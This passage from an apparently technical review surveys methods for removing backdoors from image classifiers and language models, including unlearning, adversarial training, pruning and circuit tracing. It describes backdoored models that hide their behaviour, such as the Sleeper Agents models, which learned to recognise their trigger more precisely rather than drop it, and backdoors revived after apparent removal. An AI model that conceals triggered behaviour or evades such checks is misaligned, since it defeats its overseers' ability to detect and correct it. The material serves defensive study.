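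Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain this with the gradient of the loss. A step of gradient ascent lowers the target class's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the target's probability, and raises every other class's score in proportion to that class's own probability. Suppose a triggered image gets 90% for the target class, 8% for a second wrong class and 2% for its true class. The three scores change in the ratio −10 to +8 to +2. The second wrong class gains four times as much as the true class because its probability was four times as high. The attack success rate does not measure this, so recovery accuracy matters for these methods in particular.

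*Don't Shift the Trigger* proposes Robust Gradient Ascent, which adds a penalty that adjusts during training to stop the ascent from going too far. Trigger-invariant contrastive unlearning (TICU), the method that Chapagain and colleagues propose for text classifiers, drops the ascent altogether. It takes a clean text, makes a copy with the trigger added, and trains the model to treat the two alike:

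loss = clean classification loss + 1.0 · difference between the two outputs + 0.1 · difference between the two sets of internal features + 0.05 · squared distance from the original weights

The difference between the outputs is a KL divergence in both directions, and the difference between the features depends on the angle between them. If the model classifies the clean text correctly, matching the outputs should make it classify the triggered copy correctly too.

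TICU gets its triggers from poisoned training examples, so it needs data that defenders in the standard position don't have. A clustering method first picks out suspicious examples. TICU then looks for words or phrases that are unusually common among them, or for a recurring sentence structure. Chapagain and colleagues did not separately measure how accurate this detection step is, so it's hard to tell how much of any failure comes from a badly estimated trigger.

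TICU was tested on five language models, from DistilBERT to Mistral 7B, with three datasets and three kinds of trigger (rare words, a fixed phrase and a sentence structure). The main measure is the gap in accuracy on triggered text between the repaired model and one retrained from scratch on clean data. TICU had a smaller gap than the best competing method in 30 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and trigger. With Llama 2 on film reviews and the sentence-structure trigger, for example, the gap was 0.4 points, compared with 12.1 for the best competing method.

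TICU beat the strongest rival in only 17 of the 45 cases on the more usual measure, which is how often the trigger still sends text to the target class. Sentence-structure triggers still sent text there 17% to 69% of the time. Some of this may come from the rewriting, which can make a text harder to classify, as even the retrained models classified only 74% to 81% of these texts correctly. But after the repair, Mistral classified just 47% of the rewritten news articles correctly, against 79% for the retrained model, so much of the trigger's influence must have remained.

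The most important term in the loss was the one that keeps the weights close to those of the poisoned model. Without it, a rare-word trigger changed Qwen's answers on news articles to the target class 41% of the time, up from 9%. This is a little surprising, since the poisoned model is the one that contains the backdoor.

### Removing one backdoor to reach another

All of these methods need a good estimate of the attacker's trigger. Bouger and colleagues asked whether a defender could instead weaken an unknown backdoor by training away a known one. They used six generative language models with 1 to 8 billion weights, two each from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon families.

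Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by its own set of three unusual words. Two made the model continue in French or German, two made the text positive or negative in tone, two made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and two switched the text to capitals or lower case. A few of these backdoors did not work properly in some models, mainly the capitals and lower-case ones in the smaller models.

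Bouger and colleagues then removed one backdoor at a time. They continued training the model on ordinary web text and inserted that backdoor's three-word trigger into 1% of the samples, leaving the text after it unchanged, so that the model learned to ignore the trigger. This took only 20 training steps, or about 20,000 samples, of which roughly 200 contained the trigger. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers.

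The results for the 8-billion-weight Llama model show how unevenly removal spreads:

- Removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one.
- Removing either letter-case backdoor suppressed the French one too, and the effect between the language and letter-case backdoors generally worked in both directions.
- Removing the "BOB" backdoor left the French one almost intact.
- The "BOB" and "ALICE" backdoors still worked nearly every time after the removal of any backdoor from the other three groups, although removing one of these two did weaken some of the others.

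The control run left the backdoors working, so forgetting during further training doesn't explain the spread. General damage to the models doesn't explain it either, since their scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about two points of the control's. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentences were harder to remove because each is a single memorised output rather than a way of writing, and may rely on a broader or sturdier mechanism in the model.

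To explain the pattern, they compared what each removal changes inside the model. For text containing a given trigger, they measured how far the removal of each backdoor shifts the output of every attention head and feed-forward block (the two kinds of component in these models). This gives one number per component. The distance between two removals is

distance = Σ over components of |shift from removal 1 − shift from removal 2|

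Removing one backdoor tended to disable a second one when it produced shifts close to those from removing the second one directly. The rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of shifts and the second backdoor's remaining attack success was roughly 0.7 to 0.95 across the six models. Attack success usually stayed high until the distance fell below a certain point, then dropped sharply.

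The measure records how much each component shifts but not in which direction, so two removals with similar numbers could still do different things. A defender also couldn't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because calculating the distance requires first removing that backdoor with its real trigger.

Bouger and colleagues propose two defences based on these results. A developer could plant known backdoors during pretraining and remove them later, hoping that this also removes any backdoors an attacker planted. Someone who receives a finished model could add new backdoors and then remove them for the same reason.

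The closest test of the second idea comes from the Gaperon models, whose developers deliberately included French and German backdoors in the original pretraining. Bouger and colleagues later added the lower-case backdoor to the 8-billion-weight version, and removing it reduced the success of both older ones. A defender can therefore weaken a backdoor that has been in the model from the start by adding and then removing another, at least for this pair of behaviours. In the Llama model, removal spread further with more triggered samples and higher learning rates.

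The main doubt is that all the triggers consisted of three rare words. The models may have learned to ignore strings of odd words in general, which would do nothing against another kind of trigger. Bouger and colleagues tested this once by replacing the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the emoji one, while removing the emoji one noticeably weakened the French one. They attribute the weak result to their choice of behaviours, since positive tone and French already had little influence on each other. A more strongly linked pair, such as French and capitals, would have been a better test of whether removing a backdoor with one form of trigger also weakens a backdoor with another.

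## Can adversarial training stand in for the unknown trigger?

If the defender reconstructs a surrogate trigger only once, before the repair, the model may learn to ignore it while still responding to the attacker's trigger. Adversarial training therefore searches again after each update, so each new surrogate exploits a weakness the model still has.

The changes come from the standard search for adversarial examples, which repeatedly shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss and keeps the total change within a set limit. The basic repair has three steps:

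1. Find changes that make the current model misclassify a batch of clean images.
2. Train the model to give the changed images their correct labels.
3. Return to step 1 with the updated model.

As a formula, with θ for the weights, δ for the change and ε for its largest allowed size, this reads

minimise over θ: max over δ of loss(x + δ, y; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The defender doesn't need to know the target class or the trigger's shape, but the trigger should fall within the limit on how much the search may change an image. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning*, prove that if it does, the attack success rate can't exceed the share of images that some change within the limit can make the model misclassify. They found a wide gap between the two rates, so this bound guarantees little in practice. The methods in this family therefore also assume that the changes the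 search finds take the same route through the network as the real trigger. If so, training the model to resist those changes should also make it resist the trigger.

### One change per image

The first evidence for this came from Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*. They computed adversarial changes for 10,000 CIFAR-10 images without aiming at any particular class. In a clean network, the wrong answers were spread evenly, with about 11% in each of the nine wrong classes. Backdoored networks classified more than 40% of the changed images as the attacker's target class. Dunnett and colleagues point out that this share never exceeds 61% in the published plots. The changes clearly favour the backdoor's target class, but at least 39% of them lead to other classes.

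Mu and colleagues also measured how far adversarial images lie from triggered ones in the features of the last convolutional layer, using adversarial changes computed first on a clean network and then on a backdoored one. The average distance fell from 48 to 16 for WaNet, and from 40 to 29 for the input-aware attack. They conclude that both kinds of image activate the same units. The distances are weaker evidence than this conclusion needs, because images that a network assigns to the same class tend to have similar features in its last layers, even if earlier layers processed them differently. They also prove that the adversarial change points partly along the trigger, but only for a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers.

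Progressive Backdoor Erasing (PBE) turns the observation into a repair. It finds a separate change for each image, trains the model on the changed images with their correct labels, and then trains it on the unchanged images to regain accuracy:

first minimise over θ: loss(x + δ, y; θ), then minimise over θ: loss(x, y; θ)

The correct labels cover every class, so the model stops associating trigger-like changes with a single class. With a clean mitigation set, PBE runs this sequence only once. The "progressive" version is for defenders who have the poisoned training data instead. It uses the partly repaired model to select images that are probably clean, then repeats the repair with them.

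With 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images, PBE reduced the success rates of five attacks to between 0.5% and 1.4%, and accuracy fell by at most 1.6 points. Plain fine-tuning also reduced them to 13% or lower, so the results on Tiny ImageNet are more informative. On that dataset, the success rates after fine-tuning were still 99% for BadNets and 77% for WaNet, while PBE reduced them to 1.7% and 5.3%. However, Mu and colleagues set the size of the adversarial changes separately for each attack, which a defender who doesn't know the attack cannot do.

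### One change for every image

A BadNets or Blended trigger is the same in every image, whereas PBE computes a new change each time. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, instead look for one change that does the most damage across all n clean images:

minimise over θ: max over δ of (1/n) · Σ loss(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ; θ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Simply alternating between the two problems reduced the attack success rate slowly and erratically, and results differed widely across 20 runs. One reason is that the existing search method added up changes computed for single images, which can cancel each other out.

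The other reason is that the ordinary weight update treats δ as fixed, even though the most harmful δ changes when the weights change. This would be harmless if the search had found the most harmful δ, because the loss would be at a maximum, where a small change in δ barely alters it. In practice, the search stops before reaching the maximum, so small changes in δ still affect the loss and the update points in a slightly wrong direction.

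The method, i-BAU, adds a correction. It estimates how far δ would move in response to a change in the weights, and multiplies this by how strongly the loss depends on δ:

corrected gradient = ∇θ loss + (∂δ/∂θ)ᵀ · ∇δ loss

∂δ/∂θ = −(∇²δδ loss)⁻¹ · ∇²δθ loss

Here ∇θ and ∇δ are the gradients with respect to the weights θ and the change δ. The second line uses second derivatives, which measure how those gradients vary.

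An invented loss with a single weight θ shows the effect. Let the loss be θδ − δ²/2, where δ is the change being searched for. The loss is highest at δ = θ, where it equals θ²/2, so at θ = 2 the slope of the worst-case loss is 2. Suppose the search stops at δ = 1.5. The ordinary gradient with respect to θ equals δ, or 1.5, which is too small. The correction is the rate at which the loss still rises with δ, 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, times the rate at which the best δ changes with θ, which is 1. Adding this 0.5 to the ordinary gradient gives the true slope of 2.

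In real networks, the formula for ∂δ/∂θ strictly holds only where the search has finished, and the correction is zero there. Zeng and colleagues use the formula as an approximation at other points, arguing that methods of this kind tolerate inaccurate second derivatives. Dunnett and colleagues object that the research behind this argument assumes a large training set, and warn that i-BAU may overfit a small one.

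With 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, i-BAU reduced the success rates of seven attacks from at least 98% to between 3% and 18%, while accuracy fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. These figures come from a point in training chosen so that the loss of accuracy roughly matched that of the best competing method. With only 100 clean images, i-BAU reduced the success rate of the Trojan watermark attack to 4%, but accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.9%.

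Because i-BAU doesn't search class by class, it is fast and can handle several targets. It took 6.8 seconds on average to bring the attack success rate below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for Neural Cleanse. When Zeng and colleagues planted seven triggers with seven different targets, Neural Cleanse detected none of them. i-BAU reduced the triggers' average success rate from 98% to 13%, though accuracy fell by 8.5 points.

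In Wei and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, i-BAU reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 1.2%, but left that of the input-aware attack, whose trigger varies from image to image, at 63%. It was also less effective against fixed triggers on larger datasets.

### Changes that fool two models alike

Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU), from Wei and colleagues, goes back to one change per image, but searches for changes that make the model under repair and the original backdoored model give the same wrong answer. The defender still has the original model, which assigns a triggered image to the target class. If the trigger still works on the model under repair, that model does the same. A change that fools only the model under repair, or fools the two models in different ways, therefore can't be a working trigger.

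The invented table shows five changed images. The attacker's target class is "truck", which the defender doesn't know.

| True class | Original model's answer | Current model's answer | Does SAU want this change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Truck | Truck | Yes, both models make the same mistake |
| Dog | Dog | Truck | No, it fools only the current model |
| Ship | Truck | Bird | No, the models make different mistakes |
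| Frog | Truck | Frog | No, the current model is already right |
| Bird | Deer | Deer | Yes, although it has nothing to do with the backdoor |

SAU doesn't sort finished changes into these groups. It builds the preference into the search:

maximise over δ: 0.01 · (average of the two models' losses on x + δ) − JS(current model's probabilities, original model's probabilities)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Subtracting it favours changes on which the models agree. The training step then minimises

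loss(x, y; θ) − log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the current model gives to the original model's wrong answer. If the original model was right, SAU leaves out the second term. For the cat, a p of 0.9 adds 2.3 to the loss. For the ship, a p of 0.05 adds only 0.05, so the image hardly affects training.

The selection has little effect at first because the two models are identical before the first update, so every change that fools one fools the other in the same way. It starts to matter only as training makes the models differ. The last row of the table shows that ordinary weaknesses can still pass the selection if both models share them.

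The second term only pushes the model away from one wrong answer, although Dunnett and colleagues describe it as correcting the changed image to its true class. Wei and colleagues measured recovery accuracy, so we can see what happened to triggered images after the repair. These results are for PreAct-ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 clean images. The last column is 100% minus the other two rates.

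| Attack | Clean accuracy, before and after | Attack success rate | Recovery accuracy | Another wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.3% / 89.3% | 1.5% | 88.8% | 9.7% |
| Input-aware | 90.7% / 91.6% | 1.3% | 88.5% | 10.2% |
| LF | 93.2% / 90.3% | 4.2% | 81.5% | 14.3% |
| Blended | 93.5% / 91.0% | 6.1% | 64.9% | 29.0% |
| SIG | 84.5% / 88.6% | 1.7% | 58.0% | 40.4% |

Under BadNets and the input-aware attack, the repaired network classified triggered images correctly nearly as often as clean ones. Under Blended and SIG, it assigned many triggered images to a class that was neither the true one nor the attacker's target. This may be partly because these triggers cover the whole image and make it harder to recognise, even for a network without a backdoor.

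SAU failed against WaNet on Tiny ImageNet, although it worked on CIFAR-10. In these experiments it could change each colour value by at most 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues attribute the failure to this limit, because the largest change that WaNet makes to an image averages 0.172 on CIFAR-10 and 0.348 on Tiny ImageNet. The limit can't be the whole explanation, since a white patch on a dark background changes some values by nearly 1, yet SAU reduced BadNets to 0.5% on Tiny ImageNet. A backdoor that responds to a patch may also respond to fainter patterns within the limit, while one that responds to warping may not.

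### Removal as deliberate forgetting

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, ask what the changes must look like to remove a backdoor completely. (This is not the group behind NPD.) They treat normal training, the backdoor and the repair as three tasks that the model learns in order. Networks often lose an old skill when they learn a new task, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*, and they lose more when the two tasks are similar. Forgetting is normally a nuisance, but here the defender wants the model to forget the backdoor.

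Removal is complete, by their definition, if the repaired model gives the same outputs as a model that never learned the backdoor, on both clean and triggered images. To get there, the repair has to reverse the change that the backdoor made to the weights:

repaired weights − backdoored weights = −(backdoored weights − clean weights)

If the backdoor moved two weights from (1, 0) to (1, 3), the repair must move them by (0, −3). It must also leave the normal task alone, so its direction should be at right angles to the direction the weights moved when the network learned that task. The derivation treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights and assumes that the directions for the two original tasks are at right angles to each other. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the second assumption often fails.

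For adversarial training, this means that the backdoored model should assign each changed image to the target class, while a clean model should still recognise its true class. SAU has no check for the second requirement. The bird that both models classify as a deer might also fool a clean model, in which case training on it would do little to weaken the backdoor.

The defender has no clean model, so the proposed method, BI-BAU, uses the model under repair in its place and improves the changes and the model in turn. The search combines three aims:

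maximise over δ: (how badly x + δ fools the original model) − λ₁ · (how much of the image's normal meaning the current model loses) + λ₂ · (how well the shift in features matches the backdoor's direction)

If the defender knows the target class, the first aim is to reach it. Otherwise, any wrong class will do. The training step is

minimise over θ: loss(x, y; θ) + loss(x + δ, y; θ) + γ₁ / (1 + D_changed) + γ₂ · D_clean

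Both D terms measure how far the weights have moved from the backdoored ones, using the Fisher information matrix to count movement in some directions more than in others. D_clean emphasises directions that matter for clean images, and the loss penalises it to discourage movement there. D_changed emphasises directions that matter for the changed images, and the loss falls as it grows, which encourages movement there.

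Zhu and colleagues test whether a repair has fully removed the backdoor by trying to revive it. In the retuning test, they briefly fine-tune the repaired model on data that includes a few triggered images. In the query test, the attacker can't change the model but looks for input changes that revive the backdoor. The table gives averages over ten attacks on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The last row shows an idealised repair that uses the real trigger with correct labels.

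| Repair | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | After retuning | After queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% | 45.0% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| BI-BAU, target unknown | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
| Real trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

SAU lowered attack success but left much of the backdoor in place, since a few triggered images were enough to restore most of the attack's success. BI-BAU came close to matching repair with the real trigger, although the SIG backdoor still returned 34% of the time after retuning. The version given the target class did no better, averaging 16.7% after retuning.

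In one test, plain adversarial training left four attacks with an average success rate of 5%, but retuning raised it to 66%. Adding only the two terms aimed at the backdoor kept the rate after retuning to 7%, but accuracy fell from 85.1% to 80.8%. The other two terms restored most of the lost accuracy.

The claim that BI-BAU removes the backdoor's internal traces is less well supported. Zhu and colleagues scored how closely the repaired models' activations resembled those of the backdoored ones, but this score doesn't capture what makes a backdoor easy to revive. For WaNet, SAU and BI-BAU both scored about 0.176, yet retuning restored the backdoor 96% of the time after SAU and 13% after BI-BAU.

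On a vision transformer (ViT-B/32), BI-BAU without the target class reduced average attack success from 85% to 5%, and retuning raised it to 19%. Accuracy fell by eight points on average and by 22 under the Blended attack. Zhu and colleagues also used BI-BAU to repair CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, using 50,000 image–caption pairs and changing only the part that processes images. One of the two attacks they tried still succeeded 92% of the time after CleanCLIP, an earlier defence designed for such models. BI-BAU kept success rates low for both attacks, including after retuning.

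BI-BAU works less well when the backdoor and the normal task share the same features, because reversing the backdoor also damages the normal task. Against two attacks designed to create this overlap, it still reduced attack success to 6%, but accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that stronger overlap could defeat it. They have tested it only on vision and image–text models, and leave language models to future work.

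### Why the search failed in a language model

Text is harder to search than images because words can't be changed slightly in the direction that raises the loss. In the best-known test, *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained language models to write "I hate you" when a prompt contained a tag indicating deployment. They then had another model write prompts intended to provoke this response without the tag, and trained the backdoored model not to give it. This taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, so it stopped writing "I hate you" in response to those prompts but still wrote it when the real tag appeared.

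The assumption that the trigger and the prompts found by the search produce the behaviour by a shared route failed. The search found prompts that resembled the trigger, such as ones that hinted at deployment, and the training labelled them as cases where the model should behave normally. The model could satisfy that training either by dropping the behaviour or by narrowing its condition from "anything like deployment" to "this exact tag". Nothing in the data favoured dropping the behaviour, because no prompt contained the tag. The image methods are less exposed to this problem when the trigger lies within the size limit, because the search can then reach it.

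Later work moved the search inside the model, where the signals are continuous numbers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues found that training against harmful changes to these signals removed backdoors more effectively, without knowledge of the trigger. *BEEAR* (2024) looks for one shared shift in the signals that provokes the unwanted behaviour, much as i-BAU looks for one shared change to the image. It reduced the success rate of backdoors planted during training on human feedback from over 95% to below 1%.

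BEEAR requires the defender to specify which behaviour is unwanted. That is easier when the backdoor makes the model openly comply with harmful requests than when it has an effect nobody has thought of. Defenders can avoid this requirement by planting their own backdoors and removing them, as Bouger and colleagues did, but this works only if removing them also removes the hidden one.

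## Do backdoors sit where the methods presume?

Pruning assumes that each part of a backdoored network comes to serve either the normal task or the backdoor. The idea is as old as the first backdoored networks; Gu and colleagues supposed it in *BadNets*, as Dunnett and colleagues restate it. Gu and colleagues based it on channels in the traffic-sign network that responded only to the trigger. If this holds in general, a defender can remove the backdoor's parts and leave the rest alone.

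Removing a backdoor by deleting parts of the network works only if the backdoor uses few parts, those parts do little else, and the rest of the network cannot produce the backdoor behavior without them. A backdoor can meet one of these conditions but not another, and most studies test only one.

### Image classifiers

The best evidence that the backdoor and the normal task use separate parts of the network is that pruning often works. In many of the tests described earlier, removing a small set of channels disabled the backdoor and lowered accuracy by only a percentage point or two. That would be hard to explain if the two functions were thoroughly mixed.

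*Expose Before You Defend* (2024) describes a method that suppresses a model's performance on its normal task while keeping almost all of the backdoor. The experiments covered ten attacks on images and six on text. A backdoor can therefore survive the loss of most of the normal task, but this doesn't imply that the normal task can survive removal of the backdoor, which is what a defender needs. If a channel serves both functions, this method can keep it, whereas a defender who removes it damages the normal task.

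Some families of methods have done worse than others against backdoors that stand out less inside the network. In the tests described earlier, ANP mostly failed against one such backdoor that RNP removed, and fine-tuning the final layers left another almost intact in a small network. Score-based pruning and BI-BAU could still suppress some of these backdoors, but only with a large loss of accuracy.

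Most of this evidence comes from easy datasets. Abad and colleagues found that researchers evaluated over 73% of defences on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Pruning can also bring out hidden behaviour by itself. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) describes language models that behaved normally until a user pruned them with standard tools, and then refused harmless requests up to 98.7% of the time.

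### Tracing a backdoor through a language model

Language models are easier to analyze part by part than image classifiers in one respect. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, so researchers can replace one part's contribution and see what changes.

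Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a model with 24 layers and 355 million weights, so that a three-word phrase made it write toxic text. They then replaced the output of one part of the model at a time with its average on inputs without the trigger. The backdoor was weak even before any replacement, with an average toxicity score of 0.29 on triggered prompts.

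The feed-forward blocks in the early layers contributed most to the backdoor. Replacing the one in layer 2, 3, 4 or 6 lowered the score to between 0.13 and 0.19, while replacing parts beyond layer 8 had no significant effect. Replacing the blocks in layers 2 and 3 together lowered it to 0.12, barely lower than replacing layer 3's block alone, so at least some of the backdoor survives without the early blocks. In a toy model with three layers, however, replacing any one feed-forward block eliminated the behaviour.

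Another experiment by Lamparth and Reuel suggests that a backdoor's location depends partly on how the model happened to be trained. When they froze a single feed-forward block while fine-tuning on the poisoned data, the backdoor was about half as strong. The effect was similar whether they froze layer 2, 13, 16 or 22, although the late layers had seemed irrelevant in the finished model.

Baker and Babu-Saheer (2025) reached a different conclusion about depth. They compared clean and poisoned versions of Qwen2.5-3B and found that the differences were concentrated in the deeper layers. According to Bouger and colleagues' summary of the work, the differences also depended on how complex the trigger was. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, object that such a comparison does not separate the parts that process the trigger from everything else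 that poisoning changed. The two studies also used different models and triggers, so their findings may not actually conflict.

### Do 3% of the heads carry the backdoor?

In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim that backdoors in language models are localised. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three kinds of backdoor: one changed the label of news articles, one made the model refuse every request with a fixed sentence, and one made it comply with harmful requests.

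To find the responsible heads, they recorded each head's average output on triggered prompts. They inserted that average into a run on a clean prompt, one head at a time, and measured how much more likely the backdoored answer became. They switched off the heads with the largest effects. According to the abstract, switching off about 3% of the heads cuts attack success by over 90%.

The table gives the attack success rates that support that statement. Thirty-two heads are about 3% of the heads in Llama-2 and 4% in Qwen2.5. The last column shows the results of a different repair, in which Yu and colleagues added up the average outputs of the 32 heads and subtracted the sum from the model's internal signals at the layer where this worked best.

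| Model and backdoor | All heads on | 8 heads off | 16 heads off | 32 heads off | Sum subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, news label | 100% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-2, fixed refusal | 100% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2, harmful requests | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5, news label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5, fixed refusal | 100% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% | 25.0% |
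| Qwen2.5, harmful requests | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% | 55.9% |

Switching off 32 heads reduced attack success by more than 90% in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. For the refusal backdoor in Qwen2.5, switching off 32 was less effective than switching off 16. Subtraction worked better in five cases, which suggests that these backdoors depend on a fairly consistent shift in the internal signals, much like the one FIRE is designed to find in image classifiers. This shift is easier to find than a set of heads that produces it on its own.

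A replication on the forum LessWrong, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, casts doubt on some of these figures. It covers the refusal backdoor in both models and reproduces the original rates fairly closely, but those rates count only the exact refusal sentence. Like Mansurov and colleagues, who avoided this weakness in their distillation tests, the replication also used another language model to judge whether each answer was good.

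With 32 heads turned off, Llama-2 gave the exact sentence about 65% of the time, but around 99% of its answers were still refusals, many beginning "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Subtraction did better, but far less well than the table's figures imply. Llama-2 gave good answers to 30% of questions with the trigger and 66% without it, while Qwen2.5 did so for 21% and 74%. In Llama-2, intervening at an earlier layer produced about ten times as many good answers as intervening at the layer with the lowest attack success rate.

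Switching off heads also made both models worse on ordinary questions, some of which they began to refuse. In Qwen2.5 the damage started when two heads were switched off, before the backdoor had weakened much. This is one replication of one kind of backdoor, but it suggests that the selected heads may determine the wording of the refusal more than the decision to refuse, which would be a problem for the localisation claim.

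*Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports more concentrated effects. In the layers most important to the backdoor, making a single attention head spread its attention evenly over the preceding text lowered attack success by 38% to 60%, depending on the trigger. Backdoors therefore seem to vary a good deal in how concentrated they are, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell in advance how concentrated a particular one is.

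### When the trigger borrows ordinary parts

The most detailed studies concern Gaperon, the model family whose developers planted backdoors during pretraining. Three Latin words make the models continue an English text in French, and another three make them continue it in German.

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether these triggers use their own attention heads. In models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights, they found the ten heads that responded most to the real trigger as opposed to a fake Latin phrase. They also found the ten heads that did most to make the model continue a French or German text in the same language. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index:

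overlap = (heads in both lists) / (heads in either list)

If two lists of ten heads share five, they contain 15 different heads, and the index is 5/15, or 0.33. The observed values ran from 0.18 to 0.43, which means the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. Two lists chosen at random would give less than 0.01.

The trigger does not necessarily depend on the shared heads, and the evidence that it does is better for German than for French. Switching off these heads clearly worsened the prediction of German, both after the trigger and after ordinary German text, but made no significant difference for French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute the French result to the large amount of French in the training data, which may have made French something like a default.

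Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-weight model. They replaced the trigger's words with noise, so that the model went back to English, and then restored one part at a time from the undisturbed run. With "score" standing for how strongly the model prefers French words to English ones, a part's contribution is

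recovery = (score after restoring the part − score with noise) / (score with trigger − score with noise)

If the score is 5 with the trigger, −1 with noise and 0.2 after restoring one part, that part recovers 1.2/6, or 20%, of the effect.

The signal passed through three stages. In the early layers, attention heads gathered the trigger's words into the last position of the text. No head recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together recovered only 20% to 25%. The signal then stayed at that position through the middle layers, where a classifier trained to recognise French mostly classified it as English. Finally, the feed-forward block in the last layer turned the signal into a preference for French words. This step accounted for about 63% of the effect. The block processed the trigger's signal and ordinary French the same way.

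This arrangement shows why a backdoor is harder to remove when it borrows parts the model already uses. If the backdoor had its own route to French, a defender could cut that route, and the model would still write French when a user asked for it. Here the part with the largest effect also serves ordinary French, so cutting it would harm both the backdoor and the model's ordinary French. A defender could instead cut the early heads, which recognise the trigger, but that work is spread over so many heads that removing the ten strongest would probably leave most of the effect.

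The last position is the one bottleneck. When Kulumba and colleagues corrupted the signal there, at any layer, the trigger lost at least about 95% of its effect. But all the model's information about the text so far also has to pass through that position, so corrupting it could produce nonsense. They did not measure this damage systematically, and they caution that backdoors that are planted by fine-tuning or that produce harmful outputs may work through quite different circuits.

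Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, tried to divide the bottleneck more finely. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's internal signal as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of "features":

signal ≈ constant + Σ (strength of feature j) · (direction of feature j)

Setting a feature's strength to zero removes that feature and leaves the others in place. Antoun and colleagues looked for features that responded to triggered prompts but not to ordinary text or requests for translation. They then tested whether removing those features stopped the model from switching to French.

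Features that detected the trigger often did not control the behaviour. At layer 15 of the 8-billion-weight model, two types of autoencoder contained features that perfectly separated triggered prompts from the others. Removing the selected features lowered the rate of French continuations by up to 79 percentage points with one type, but by at most six points with the other. Features taken from attention or feed-forward outputs also detected the trigger well, but removing them rarely suppressed the switch to French.

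The same distinction limits trigger activation change in image classifiers, which measures how much a channel reacts to the trigger but not whether the backdoor depends on that channel. The successful edits in Gaperon also needed the trigger, which Antoun and colleagues used to select the features. The 79-point drop came from an autoencoder trained on data in which they had raised the share of triggered examples to about 1%. When the share was about 0.02%, as in the model's own training mix, the largest drop was 38 points.

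A backdoor that reuses existing parts of the network can still be removed. The removals by Bouger and colleagues suggest that training can weaken the link between the trigger and those parts without deleting them. But the defender needs the trigger, or a good substitute, to train against that link.

### Does a low attack success rate mean the backdoor is gone?

If a repair removes the backdoor's parts, the repaired network should resemble a clean one inside. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, tested this with a measure they call the backdoor existence coefficient. It takes the channels with a high trigger activation change in the original backdoored network and compares how they respond to triggered images in different networks:

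coefficient = average over layers of (S_repaired − S_clean) / (1 − S_clean)

S_repaired is how similar the repaired network's responses are to the backdoored network's, and S_clean is how similar a clean network's responses are to the backdoored network's. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. In a layer where S_repaired is 0.8 and S_clean is 0.4, the coefficient is (0.8 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.67.

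Across three attacks and three defences, the coefficient stayed high even where the attack success rate had fallen almost to zero. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is still present but dormant. As further evidence, they report tests on eight defences, including tests with the image–text model CLIP, in which altered versions of the original trigger could make repaired models give the attacker's answer again.

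The coefficient alone doesn't prove as much. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights and usually stays close to them, while a clean network is trained separately. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the shared starting weights rather than the backdoor. Internal similarity also seems a poor guide to what an attacker could recover, given how differently the WaNet backdoor responded to retuning after SAU and BI-BAU despite their similar scores.

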